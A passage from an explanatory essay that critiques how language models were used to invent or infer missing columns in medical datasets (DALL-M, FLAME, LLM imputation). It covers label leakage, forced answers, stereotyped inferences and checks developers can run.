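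If heart rates in the emergency department have a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, GPT-4's error of 1.344 for heart rate means it would typically be off by 21 beats per minute. Someone who gave the same answer for every patient would typically be off by 18.

GPT-4's estimates may still contain some information about the patients. If they vary as much as the real values and are right on average, a score of 1.548 implies a correlation of 1 − 1.548/2, or about 0.23. The correlation would instead be about 0.35 if the estimates varied as much as the real values but were half a standard deviation too high on average, and about zero if they were right on average but varied only three quarters as much.

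The team's choice of comparison is defensible, because synthetic data should vary as real data do, and a column in which every heart rate is 85 would be useless. But Hsieh and colleagues wanted to know whether the values were accurate for each patient, and a correlation of 0.23 is poor evidence of that. A newer model would probably score better, if only by keeping its guesses closer to the average, but it still couldn't determine a patient's temperature from a report that doesn't mention it.

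In the same experiment, a transformer that the team trained on X-rays, reports and clinical data had a suspiciously low mean squared error of 0.013, and 0.003 for temperature. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °F, the typical temperature error is 0.05 °F, which is half the smallest step on an ordinary thermometer, and no chest X-ray contains enough information to predict temperature that precisely.

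The transformer may have received the vital signs among its inputs, or the team may have tested it on patients from its training data. The vital signs it predicted may also have been on a different scale, from 0 to 1, where a standard deviation of 0.11 would be unremarkable and a model that gave everyone the average would score about 0.013. (The journal version also gives the training objective as cross-entropy, which is normally used for predicting categories.) Until someone settles this, the result is not evidence of how well a model can infer vital signs from an X-ray.

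### What the new columns did for prediction

The team then trained four kinds of downstream model with and without the invented findings, for which it had no true values. The clearest results are for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The smallest set of yes-or-no decisions that reproduces its published scores has 370, with the lesion present in 98 and absent in 272. That would be 74 test patients if each one counts once for each of the five lesions.

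| Features given to XGBoost | Lesions found, of 98 | False alarms, of 272 | F1 | Published "AUC" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 recorded | 17 | 26 | 0.241 | 0.539 |
| 78, with GPT-4's additions | 41 | 22 | 0.509 | 0.669 |
| 91, with the radiologists' suggestions | 40 | 22 | 0.500 | 0.664 |
| 91, without retrieved knowledge | 39 | 34 | 0.456 | 0.636 |

With the additional columns, XGBoost found more than twice as many lesions and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Even with so few test patients, a difference of 24 lesions is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13 features the radiologists suggested had no visible effect.

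In every row, the published "AUC" is the average of the share of lesions found and the share of lesion-free decisions that were correct, both at a single cut-off. For the 8 recorded features, that is (17/98 + 246/272)/2 = 0.539. The term usually refers to the AUROC, which covers every cut-off and would probably be higher here because XGBoost flagged very few patients. The published scores can be compared with each other, but not with AUROCs from other studies.

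Hsieh and colleagues claim gains for XGBoost of about 25 points in precision and recall and 16.5 points in F1. The precision and recall figures match XGBoost's results, but its F1 rose by 26.8 points, more than they claimed. In the journal version, the 16.5-point gain matches the result for TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, whose F1 rose from 0.274 to 0.440. The match may be a coincidence, because the preprint already gave the 16.5 figure when its table showed a gain of only 9.5 points for TabNet.

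The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution. Here, GPT-4 filled in the same 91 columns without the textbook answers from the second phase. XGBoost kept about 78% of its gain in "AUC", or (0.636 − 0.539)/(0.664 − 0.539). It found one fewer lesion and raised 12 more false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance.

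The team concludes that the retrieved knowledge is vital and that all the models did notably worse without it. TabNet did lose about half of its gain, but the random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, barely changed. Its AUC went from 0.6177 to 0.6174, and its F1 rose slightly. So most of the improvement in the tree-based models came from something other than Radiopaedia and Wikipedia.

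### The answer in the prompt

The most likely source is the radiology report. GPT-4 received a prompt for each patient, and Hsieh and colleagues printed one in full. It begins by telling GPT-4 that it is the world's most respected radiologist, then gives the report of a 93-year-old man with weakness. The report describes a consolidation "compatible with atelectasis", a small pleural effusion and moderate cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A line headed LESIONS follows the report and lists an enlarged cardiac silhouette and atelectasis.

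Those are two of the five labels that the downstream models must predict. GPT-4 receives them in the prompt and writes values for dozens of columns, which XGBoost then uses to predict the labels. If GPT-4 gives textbook symptoms of atelectasis to every patient whose LESIONS line says atelectasis, the symptoms reveal the label, whether or not any patient has them. This is label leakage through the prompt, and an extreme case of errors that depend on the label.

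The line appears in the printed prompt, but the team may have removed it before generating the data for the experiments. The code is public, so anyone relying on the results can check whether they did.

Removing the line wouldn't be enough, however, because CheXpert extracted the downstream models' labels from the radiology reports. The label for pleural effusion therefore depends on how the report describes pleural effusion, and GPT-4's input included that report.

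Some of the new columns nearly restate the label. "Pleural effusion" is both one of the 70 generated features and one of the five targets. "Lung collapsed" means atelectasis, and "pleural thickening" is a pleural abnormality. The retrieved articles describe "small volume linear shadows" as the usual appearance of atelectasis on an X-ray, so that feature is less independent of the label than it sounds.

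Even the retrieved knowledge can reveal the label, because DALL-M uses the patient's REFLACX labels to decide which lesions to look up. The prompt for the 93-year-old man, for example, contains several paragraphs about atelectasis. With the report and the LESIONS line removed, GPT-4 could still infer the radiologists' findings from these paragraphs. Developers who search a prompt for leaks need to check how each part was selected as well as what it contains.

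If so much of the answer was in the prompt, XGBoost should have done better. It missed 57 of the 98 lesions, although a program that applied CheXpert's rules to the reports would find all 98 by definition. Perhaps the team did remove the LESIONS line. GPT-4 may also have misread many reports, or its answers about pleural effusion may have helped with only one or two of the five lesions. The low score shows that the leak was incomplete, but the leak could still explain the remaining gain.

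Results for each lesion would help to separate the two. If most of the 24 additional lesions were effusions and atelectasis, it would be natural to suspect the columns that restate those labels, and the team could retrain without them.

A more direct test is to change the prompt for the same patients. Developers could take 100 patients, replace "atelectasis" in the LESIONS line with "pleural effusion", swap the retrieved paragraphs to match, and have GPT-4 fill in the columns again. If jugular venous distension changes from "no" to "yes" in 60 of them, the column reflects the label, because the patients themselves haven't changed. Developers could test the report the same way, by deleting the sentence about the effusion and checking which symptoms disappear.

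It is also hard to say when anyone would use such a model. The prompt needs a radiologist's report, and once that report exists, a doctor can read in it whether there is an effusion.

### True, False and nothing in between

The printed prompt gives GPT-4 a numbered list of features and a template for answering each one with True or False, followed by "because" and a reason. The template has no option for "not stated", so GPT-4 has to decide whether the 93-year-old man smokes, has chest pain or has recently had an anesthetic, although his report mentions none of these.

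(One item on the list is "oxygen saturation: True / False", which has no sensible answer at all.)

A forced "False" can mean that the patient doesn't have the feature or that nobody recorded it. For example, 40 of 100 patients might smoke, while the reports mention smoking for only 5 of them. If GPT-4 answers "False" whenever the report doesn't mention smoking, it marks 95 patients as non-smokers, and 35 of them smoke. That is 37%, compared with 40% of all patients, so a "False" barely lowers the probability that a patient smokes.

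GPT-4 might instead guess from the retrieved text about the disease. That text names smoking as a risk factor for atelectasis, so GPT-4 might answer "True" for smoking when a patient has atelectasis. This is worse, because the guesses then follow the label. The prompt encourages this by instructing GPT-4 to check that its prediction agrees with its prior knowledge. Under that instruction, a prediction that correctly describes an atypical patient would count as a mistake to correct.

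Earlier in the process, GPT-4 could say that it didn't know. The same prompt includes a retrieved answer that the relevant laboratory data for atelectasis "are not provided in the given information". Developers can allow the same answer about patients by adding "not stated" to the template and passing it on as a missing value, which XGBoost accepts.

Counting the "not stated" answers would also show which columns to drop. If GPT-4 gives that answer for the breathing test in 790 of 799 patients, that column isn't worth keeping. A column that records whether a report mentions smoking is at least accurate, but allowing "not stated" doesn't remove every problem, since doctors may be more likely to mention smoking when they already suspect lung disease.

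### The case for DALL-M

Hsieh and colleagues designed DALL-M to improve on methods that expand a table by adding random noise or shuffling values. Those methods can create a patient who could not exist, for example by changing blood pressure without regard to age or illness. DALL-M is meant to keep a patient's values consistent with each other and with medical knowledge. The journal version defines an "inferable" feature by this same consistency, so "inferable" there means plausible.

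The system has several safeguards for this purpose. It takes its medical facts from reference articles, and radiologists helped to write the questions and reviewed the features. The team also set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to a low 0.1. Higher settings occasionally produced symptoms unrelated to the patient's condition. (Real patients have plenty of those. A man with atelectasis can also have a bad back.)

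Hsieh and colleagues write that even with these safeguards, generated values may not match real patients, there is no direct ground truth for them, and hallucinated features or correlations could mislead a downstream model. They call for experts to validate the data.

The most charitable reading of the results is that DALL-M extracts findings from radiology reports, although the paper describes it as generating new ones. On this reading, GPT-4 took "pleural effusion: True" from the 93-year-old man's report, which mentions an effusion, and put it in a column that XGBoost can use. The ablation is consistent with this reading because it removed the textbook answers but kept the report in the prompt.

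Language models can annotate radiology reports well. *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which Mayo Clinic researchers developed a prompt and sent it to six institutions in a script. Each site ran the same language model on its own computers and compared the output with its own reference annotations. The results were consistent across sites and diseases.

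DALL-M lacks that comparison with reference annotations. It would be easy to add for the columns that describe the X-ray. Two radiologists could read 100 reports and mark each finding as present, absent or not stated. They would mark the 93-year-old man's smoking as "not stated", so GPT-4's answer would count as unfaithful whether it was yes or no.

Even accurate extraction would not make the published test valid, because the labels come from the same reports. The extracted features could still be useful for predicting something else. If a hospital wanted to predict which patients will die within 30 days, and did so after the radiologist had finished the report, a column for pleural effusion would be a legitimate feature and probably a helpful one. Developers therefore can't decide whether a feature leaks without knowing what the model will predict and when it will make the prediction.

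### What retrieval protects against

Retrieval gives GPT-4 correct information about diseases. According to the articles on atelectasis, it doesn't cause fever, which a language model might otherwise get wrong. Hsieh and colleagues compared three ways of storing the articles by asking GPT-4 five questions about atelectasis. They tested no other lesion because GPT-4 was expensive. GPT-4 gave full answers to all five questions with the method the team chose, but with one of the other methods it replied to two of them that it didn't have the information.

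None of this adds information about the patient. Radiopaedia can show how often neck veins swell in heart failure, but it contains nothing about the 65-year-old in the example. The retrieved text can even make the data worse if GPT-4 mistakes a description of a disease for a description of the patient.

The preprint seems to contain an example. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate GPT-4's explanations with "breathing difficulty: True", justified on the grounds that the patient's report mentions fast and shallow breathing. But those words appear only in the retrieved paragraphs about atelectasis, not in the report in the printed prompt. The explanation sounds careful, cites a source and would probably satisfy a busy reviewer, but the cited evidence is about atelectasis in general.

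Developers can require GPT-4 to copy the sentence that supports each value, then use a simple program to search for that sentence in the patient's own report, but not in the retrieved text. If the search fails, the program changes the value to "not stated". The search won't catch cases where GPT-4 copies a real sentence but misinterprets it, so someone still has to read a sample.

### What a plausibility check can catch

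A range check rejects impossible values, such as an oxygen saturation of 140%, and a data type check would reject "True". A range check can also catch unit errors. The team's dataset records temperature in Fahrenheit, while the worked example uses Celsius, so a Celsius reading of 38.2 entered in the dataset would be read as 38.2°F, just above freezing.

Consistency checks compare columns with each other, and many of the features in DALL-M's list can be checked this way. "Breathing difficulty", "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" name the same symptom, so if a patient's values for them differ, at least one is wrong. The same goes for "sweating" and "diaphoresis", and for "fluid around the heart" and "pericardial effusion". A record that lists a patient as both asymptomatic and having a cough also contains an error.

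The columns that overlap with real measurements are even more useful for checking GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 had to say whether patients had a fever, low blood oxygen or a hypertensive crisis, and the original table contains their temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The printed prompt leaves out these measurements, so developers could use them to test the answers. Some disagreements would not be errors, since a patient may have had a fever at home and none at triage. But if GPT-4 reported fever no more often in patients with a temperature of 102 °F than in patients with 98 °F, there would be little reason to trust its answers about chest pain.

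These checks miss any false value that is consistent with the rest of the row. They also become less useful if developers send contradictions back to the language model to fix. Suppose the model first generates a row with a dry cough but no cough, then marks both as present on its second attempt. The row is now consistent, even though nobody has observed the patient coughing.

Expert review has a similar limit. Two radiologists rated DALL-M's features for clinical plausibility and relevance, and the team compared their ratings with the weight each downstream model gave the features. A radiologist can say that neck veins matter in a patient with an effusion, and can weed out features that make no medical sense, but this doesn't establish whether a "yes" recorded for a particular patient is true.

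The radiologists could still miss many false values if they reviewed patients one at a time. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with pleural effusion have distended neck veins, but a language model enters "yes" for all 100. Each "yes" is plausible on its own, so a reviewer would approve all of them, including the 80 that are false. A reviewer who saw the whole column would at least know that something was wrong, because no real sign is present in every patient.

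Adding a second language model as a reviewer doesn't solve this either. *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from a New York medical center. GPT-4 and a specially trained version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, voted independently on whether each report contained an error. Voting makes sense for proofreading because a mistake such as "left" for "right" often contradicts another sentence in the report, but an invented symptom may not contradict anything. Two models that have learned the same medicine are likely to make the same guess about the neck veins, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

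Developers could check whether the values in some of DALL-M's columns are true, rather than just plausible. The emergency department data in MIMIC-IV include each patient's main complaint and a pain score from 0 to 10, which developers could compare with GPT-4's answers about chest pain. Diagnosis codes could confirm many cases of chronic lung disease, and their late arrival doesn't matter if they are used only to audit a column. Discharge summaries often describe the physical examination, including the neck veins. If a patient's summary records flat veins, a "yes" from GPT-4 for distended neck veins is wrong, even if it fits the X-ray.

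## An inferred "social support" score for hospital patients: FLAME

FLAME uses a language model to score each hospital patient's social support, which nobody recorded. In *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, Li, Shi and Ward (2024) added the score to a table of MIMIC patients and found that downstream models became better at predicting where patients went after leaving the hospital. They had no true scores to compare with, so they treated the improvement as evidence that the score was meaningful.

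### From expert reasoning to a new column

Li and colleagues first developed FLAME for a program in Illinois that offers services such as drug treatment, instead of prison, to people who have committed minor offenses. Experienced case managers often guess at things the forms leave out, such as whether a client has anyone to rely on. The team wanted a language model to make these guesses for every client in the data.

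The team first prompts GPT-4 to turn each row of the table into a written profile, describing the client's neighborhood in as much detail as it can and inferring the client's socioeconomic status and likely challenges. With the help of experts, the team then writes 40 rationales that show how to infer the unrecorded attribute from recorded facts. A language model imitates these to produce about 3,000 synthetic rationales, and people and keyword filters remove the poor ones. Next, the team fine-tunes GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on the synthetic rationales. The fine-tuned model infers the attribute from each new profile, and its answer becomes a column for the downstream model.

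Li and colleagues write the reasoning as a chain,

X → (P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ) → (O₁ ∧ … ∧ Oₗ) → Z,

where X is the recorded data, the P's are the same facts as sentences, the O's are intermediate conclusions and Z is the inferred attribute. In their example, a man of 28 works part time and left school before tenth grade, so he has low socioeconomic status. He is also single, uses heroin and lives in a high-crime area, so he lacks social support. The chain concludes that he needs education, drug treatment and community service.

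The team describes this as propositional logic, in which true premises and true rules guarantee a true conclusion, but the rules here are only tendencies. Many single people have close families, and the chain cannot determine whether this man does.

For the hospital patients, experts wrote new rationales that led to "social support", which the team defined as the healthcare, family and community support available after discharge. This definition is uncomfortably close to the label, because a patient who goes to a nursing home has healthcare support there.

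### Ten points of accuracy

The downstream models had to predict one of three outcomes: home (40.19% of patients), died (19.62%) or other (40.19%). Always answering "home" would therefore be right about 40% of the time. (The two equal shares suggest that the team balanced the groups, or that somebody copied a number by mistake.)

| Downstream model | Accuracy without the score | Accuracy with the score | Gain in points |
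|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.22% | 71.22% | 6.00 |
| Neural network | 63.19% | 74.40% | 11.21 |
| Boosted trees | 64.84% | 75.56% | 10.72 |
| Random forest | 65.11% | 75.31% | 10.20 |

The gains average 9.5 points, although Li and colleagues give the average as 8.64%. Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025) reported this as "nearly 9 percent" and said the inferred factors included whether someone could look after the patient at home.

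The conference version, *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining* (Li, Shi and Ward, 2026), reports the same eight figures under the heading "ROC AUC", but its text still calls them accuracy. Accuracy and ROC AUC would not match to the second decimal for all eight models, so one of the headings is wrong. By either measure, the gain is large for a single column.

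### A test with an answer key

The Illinois data allowed a more direct test because the program had recorded each client's risk level. The team hid that level, had FLAME infer it and compared the inferred level with the recorded one. In the conference version, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was right for 77% of clients, compared with 50% to 58% for four conventional models. In the preprint, the difference was greatest for the rare "very high" category, where F1 was 0.81 for FLAME and about 0.2 for the conventional models.

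This is good evidence that FLAME can recover a recorded attribute, but risk level is unusually easy to infer. The program's partners gave the team a code book detailing the risk calculation, and the prompt includes a version of it that adds a point for unstable employment, a point for a drug problem, another if the drug is heroin, 0.3 for being male, and so on. The conventional models had to learn the formula from examples. Nobody has a similar formula for calculating a hospital patient's social support from their insurance and marital status.

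FLAME also learned from true risk scores, which the team used when generating the synthetic rationales. The preprint's results suggest that this training mattered. The fine-tuned model reached 75%, while GPT-4 without fine-tuning reached 55% from instructions alone, 60% with one worked example and 40% with three, which is about as well as boosted trees did. FLAME could not be trained this way on social support because there were no true scores for it.

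The conference version adds ratings by six criminal justice experts and two students, who gave 50 of FLAME's rationales an average of 4.48 out of 5 for correctness. The raters judged whether each rationale led to a valid and reasonable inference, so the scores measure plausibility. All 50 rationales came from the Illinois program, and none of the hospital rationales were rated.

### What a gain can prove

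Li and colleagues write that a significant gain in downstream accuracy is "strong evidence that the inferred latent features are meaningful". They support this with a lemma about logistic regression, using the log-loss

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability. Lower is better.

The first half of the lemma is that adding a column can never raise the lowest achievable loss on the training patients, because the regression can give the column a coefficient of zero and keep its old predictions. Even a column of random numbers will usually lower this loss slightly, because it will correlate a little with the outcome by chance.

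A useless column can make predictions worse for new patients. Suppose adding it lowers the total loss on the n training patients by ε. Li and colleagues construct a test set from the same n patients and one new patient, who has the outcome. If the column's random value divides the new patient's predicted probability by more than e^ε, the loss on that patient rises by more than ε, so the total test loss is higher with the column than without it. A useless column lowers the total training loss by about 0.5 on average, and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so a drop in the new patient's predicted probability from 50% to 30% would be enough.

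The lemma is correct and is a good reason to test generated features on held-out patients, as the team did. A gain on those patients suggests that the column contains usable information about the label, but it doesn't show that the information is about social support. If someone copied the discharge destination into a column named "social support", accuracy would rise to 100%.

The gain is still some evidence that the score is accurate, because real social support predicts where patients go after discharge. *Social Isolation and Social Support Influence Health Service Utilisation and Survival*, a systematic review, covers ten Australian studies of discharge destination, mostly in stroke patients, and finds that better social support and living with others were associated with more independent living afterwards. An accurate score should therefore improve the predictions, but so would several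 kinds of inaccurate score.

### Other ways to gain ten points

The score may help on a small dataset by combining recorded columns in a way that the downstream model would need many patients to learn. Li and colleagues don't give the number of patients. If each of their five runs used a different random split, the variation of one or two points between runs would be consistent with a test set of very roughly 500 to 2,000 patients, and a full dataset five times that size.

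The pattern of gains doesn't fit this explanation well. A ready-made combination should help logistic regression most, since it can't combine columns by itself, but logistic regression gained least. Before the team added the score, four quite different models all scored between 63% and 65%, as one would expect if they had already extracted most of the useful information in their columns.

The score may be mostly a proxy for age, insurance or marital status. *Factors Associated with Nursing Home Placement of All Patients*, a study of Singapore's community hospitals, found that caregiver availability and marital status were the strongest predictors of nursing home placement. A language model that gives married patients a 4 and widowed patients a 2 would therefore produce a score that predicts the label. This can explain why the column does well on its own, but it can't easily explain a ten-point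 gain in a model that already has marital status. A proxy for age could explain that gain if GPT-3.5 was given the patient's age and the downstream models were not.

**Leakage.** The preprint's appendix lists six patient fields besides the label: gender, race, marital status, insurance, language and type of admission. None describes the patient's illness or home. The list covers only categorical variables, so the models may also have had numerical ones such as age. An accuracy of 65% would be high for a model using only those six fields.

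All of the listed fields except gender are in MIMIC's table of hospital admissions. According to MIMIC's documentation, insurance, language and marital status are recorded for each admission, but the documentation doesn't specify when during the stay. So none of the listed fields is clearly recorded at discharge, though staff might update a patient's insurance while arranging a nursing home. If the downstream models also had the insurance field, any leak from such an update would raise their accuracy with or without the score, so it wouldn't explain the gain.

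GPT-3.5 would have to receive information that the downstream models did not. The same table holds the discharge time, the time of death and a flag for patients who died in the hospital, and a program that turned the whole row into a profile would include them. According to *The admissions table*, which documents the older version of MIMIC that Li and colleagues cite, staff code the final diagnoses at discharge, so these would also be a leak.

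The label could also have entered while the team was developing the prompts. When the language model got an example wrong, FLAME's procedure showed it the true answer and let it revise the prompt template. But the records contain no true answer for social support. If the team used the discharge destination instead, the model learned to predict discharge destinations under the name of social support. That would be a legitimate prediction with a misleading name if the team used only training patients, but leakage if they used test patients.

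The published figures aren't enough to determine which of these happened, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 received extra information. The team released its code, so the first thing to check is one complete patient profile.

*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) linked patients in MIMIC-IV to real data about their counties, such as education and access to transport. This did not improve predictions of death or readmission for patients in general. County averages are crude, and studies with data on individuals usually report gains. Still, it would be surprising if GPT-3.5 could do much better by guessing social support from a patient's marital status.

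### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test is to shuffle the scores among all the patients and retrain the model. If accuracy stays at 76%, the values were irrelevant and something is wrong with the experiment. Accuracy will almost certainly fall, but that rules out very little, because it would fall whether the scores measured social support, served as a proxy for something else, or leaked information about the outcome.

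Developers can learn more by shuffling scores only among patients with the same marital status, insurance and age band. Suppose accuracy is 65% without the score, 76% with it and 75% after this restricted shuffle. Ten of the eleven percentage points gained then come from those three fields, so the score is a proxy for them.

The developers can go further and exchange scores only among patients whose recorded inputs are all identical. GPT-3.5 could not distinguish these patients, so any differences between their scores should be random, and exchanging them should not reduce accuracy on average. If accuracy drops, the score contains information from outside the listed inputs, and the developers need to find the leak.

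A sham feature tests whether the idea of social support matters. Developers could run the same steps for an attribute with no bearing on discharge, such as whether the patient prefers tea to coffee, with the same patient fields, the same number of rationales and the same scale. If the tea score raises accuracy by eight points, then at most a small part of the original gain depends on social support. (GPT-3.5 might well give older patients more tea, which is exactly the kind of proxy the test should expose.)

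Researchers who study feature design use similar controls. *TabDAG* (2026), which describes a system that searches for useful features, compared true column descriptions with anonymous and shuffled ones. On a physics dataset, the best AUROC during development was 0.8146 with true descriptions, 0.8096 with anonymous ones and 0.8080 with shuffled ones. True descriptions helped a little, and shuffled ones were slightly worse than none, but the search also found improvements without true descriptions.

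A control has to change only one thing. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) has the language model choose the same number of features under true, anonymous and shuffled names, so that no list can score better just because it is longer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited controls in earlier studies and found that several also changed how the text was converted into numbers, making the results of those controls hard to interpret.

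A learning curve would test the small-dataset explanation, since a gain that comes from putting information in a better form should shrink as patients are added. The older version of MIMIC has 58,976 admissions, enough to draw the curve from a few hundred patients to tens of thousands. Reporting the gain separately for each outcome would also help. Support at home after discharge is irrelevant to a patient who dies in the hospital, so if the score makes these deaths much easier to predict, it probably reflects how ill patients are, or the death flag.

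None of these tests can show that the score is true; that requires asking patients. A hospital could ask 300 people on admission whether anyone could help them every day for their first two weeks at home, then compare their answers with the scores. Hospitals can collect such answers on a large scale. In *Using machine learning to identify social determinants of health*, Ren, Wang and colleagues used self-reported social factors from 134,807 inpatients to predict whether they would go home or to a skilled nursing facility.

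The comparison needs a baseline, as GPT-4's estimates of vital signs did. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be without one. Claude inferred people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of them were white, so always answering "white" would have been just as accurate. The social support score should be more accurate than both always giving the most common answer and using a simple rule based on age and marital status.

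Some inferred attributes are less accurate than random guesses. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a small Llama model filled in missing answers for 3,025 people in an employment survey, choosing from five options. Its accuracy was above the 20% expected by chance for job satisfaction, but below 20% for stress in every demographic group. Most people reported little stress, while the model spread its answers much more evenly across the options.

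Nobody can question the patients in MIMIC now, but their notes often record who they live with. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (2025) used a language model to extract such facts from discharge notes, including their social history sections. Developers could use those notes to audit the support scores, though not to predict the discharge. For example, a score of 1 would need explaining if the patient's note included "lives with daughter, who is a nurse".

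### Seventeen wrong neighborhoods

Li and colleagues did check one kind of inferred fact. They asked GPT-4 about income, poverty, education and employment in 50 zip codes and compared its answers with census data. They report 33 correct answers, 17 with false information and 5 that GPT-4 could not determine, a total of 55 for 50 zip codes. The conference version repeats these numbers.

The 17 most likely include the 5, because 33 and 17 add up to 50 and both kinds of response are labeled incorrect in the appendix. In that case, GPT-4 invented facts about 12 of the 50 areas, or 24%. If all 17 were inventions, the rate is either 17 out of 50 (34%) or 17 out of 55 (31%).

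For example, GPT-4 put the median household income of the town of Cicero, Indiana, at $200,000 and attributed it to booming technology startups. The census figure is $72,280. GPT-4 also gave the poverty rate as 0.5% instead of 12.3%, and claimed that nearly 90% of adults had advanced degrees, when 34% have a bachelor's degree or higher.

The team rightly gave the language model real census data for the Illinois program. When they removed the data, FLAME became much worse at inferring useful features. A current model with web access could look up facts about Cicero, but not whether Mrs. Varga's daughter lives downstairs.

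### Stereotypes

If Mrs. Varga's record lists her as widowed, a language model might infer that her social support is low, because widows often live alone and people who live alone have less help. Each step is reasonable, and a reviewer would probably approve the result.

Suppose, though, that 60% of widowed patients and 80% of married ones have someone who can help every day. A model that scores every widowed patient "low" and every married patient "high" is right that widowed patients are less likely to have daily help, but wrong about 60% of them. Exceptions like these are common. *Factors Determining Home versus Rehabilitation Discharge Following Primary Total Joint Arthroplasty* (Fang, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports on 127 people who lived alone and had a hip or knee replaced at a Boston hospital. Although living alone makes discharge to a nursing facility more likely, 62% of them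 went home.

Language models tend to exaggerate such tendencies. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with models' answers for people of the same description. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the US General Social Survey, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. If the same happens with social support, the score will follow marital status far more closely than real support does.

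Models also supply attributes when they have very little information. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave several models only the answers to a personality test and had them describe the person. GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary, and the people the models invented were about 30 years old on average. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) found that models relied on stereotypes about social circumstances when they made decisions about gender in French patient records.

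Li and colleagues looked for racial bias by searching the generated reasoning for racial terms, and found none. They also found that race was distributed similarly in the true data and the predictions, and concluded that the language model's biases did not carry over into its inferences.

The search for racial terms is weak evidence, because a model can use an assumption without stating it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested this with conversations where users brought up stereotypical topics but never mentioned their background. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the user's group from the models' internal activity. For Google's Gemma, it labeled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Asian stereotypes and 7.4% of those without them.

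Race was one of the six fields listed for the hospital patients. Developers can test its influence the same way they would test DALL-M's prompt, by changing only the race in 500 profiles and having the model score them again. If the scores change, the model is using race to guess how much help a patient has at home. If they don't, developers should repeat the test with language and insurance, which can be proxies for race.

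## Filling in missing values with a language model

Developers who use a language model to fill in missing test results can check its accuracy by hiding some known results and comparing the model's estimates with them. This is possible for C-reactive protein, which was measured in many MIMIC patients, but not for a social support score, because MIMIC has no true score for any patient. Language models have done well at filling in test results on public datasets. Whether they would do as well in a hospital depends on why the hospital's results are missing and whether the models were trained on the public data.

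### Why a result is missing

Statisticians call a value missing completely at random (MCAR) if its absence has nothing to do with the patient, for example because a laboratory dropped the tube. They call it missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, if its absence depends only on recorded facts. If a clinic measures cholesterol in everyone over 50 and in a random fifth of younger patients, then apart from chance, whether a result is missing depends only on age, and the younger patients with a result fairly represent those without one. A value is missing not at random (MNAR) if its absence depends on the value itself or on something nobody recorded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, give the example of intensive care patients too ill to undergo certain tests.

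When doctors order a test on suspicion, the missing results are often missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose doctors order C-reactive protein for 400 of 1,000 emergency patients because they look unwell, and the results average 50 mg/L. The other 600 would have averaged 10 mg/L, so filling in 50 for each of them is 40 mg/L too high on average. A method that also uses temperature and heart rate will come closer, but it can't use a doctor's impression that wasn't recorded. Developers also can't see what the 600 would have averaged, so they can't tell from the data alone whether the results are missing at random (MAR) or MNAR. A summary by Heymans and Twisk (2022) lists every imputation method as invalid under MNAR.

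The blank itself is informative. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had an anesthetic. Those whom anesthetists graded as severely ill (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest (class 1). An empty laboratory column therefore suggests a healthier patient, and a downstream model can use this if it has an extra column recording whether anyone did the test. Filling in the blank without adding that column discards the information. (Like a count of blood pressure readings, the extra column reflects staff habits and may not work in another hospital.)

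Language models make little use of such blanks unless someone explains them. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) had several sizes of Qwen3, an open model, estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients in MIMIC-IV from their laboratory tests. The 14-billion-parameter version had a log-loss (lower is better) of 0.533 when the prompt omitted unmeasured tests and 0.534 when it marked them "Not measured". Asking the model to work out what the gaps might mean raised the log-loss to 0.568. Only an explicit explanation, for example that doctors skip tests in stable patients, lowered it, to 0.426. Part of that improvement may come from lower risk estimates for everyone, since most of these patients presumably survived.

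### Eleven methods on 29 datasets

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models with six other methods on 20 public datasets, 11 of them medical, and nine artificial datasets they generated. They deleted values at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% under each of the three mechanisms, had every method fill the gaps, and compared the filled-in values with the originals.

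The two most relevant conventional methods are MICE, which predicts each incomplete column from the others by repeated regression, and missForest, which does the same with random forests. The language models received the data in blocks of 40 rows and 10 columns, with a prompt but no training for the task.

The team measured the root mean square error divided by the column's range. If heart rates run from 50 to 150, an error of 0.185 means 18.5 beats per minute. On the public datasets with 20% of values missing completely at random, Gemini 3.0 Flash had an error of 0.185 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.188, compared with 0.242 for missForest, the best conventional method in that setting. The other three language models had larger errors than these two, and the smallest, GPT-4.1 Nano, had an error of 0.252, slightly worse than missForest.

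On the artificial datasets, the order reversed. The table shows errors averaged over the three rates of missing values.

| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Artificial, MCAR | Artificial, MAR | Artificial, MNAR |
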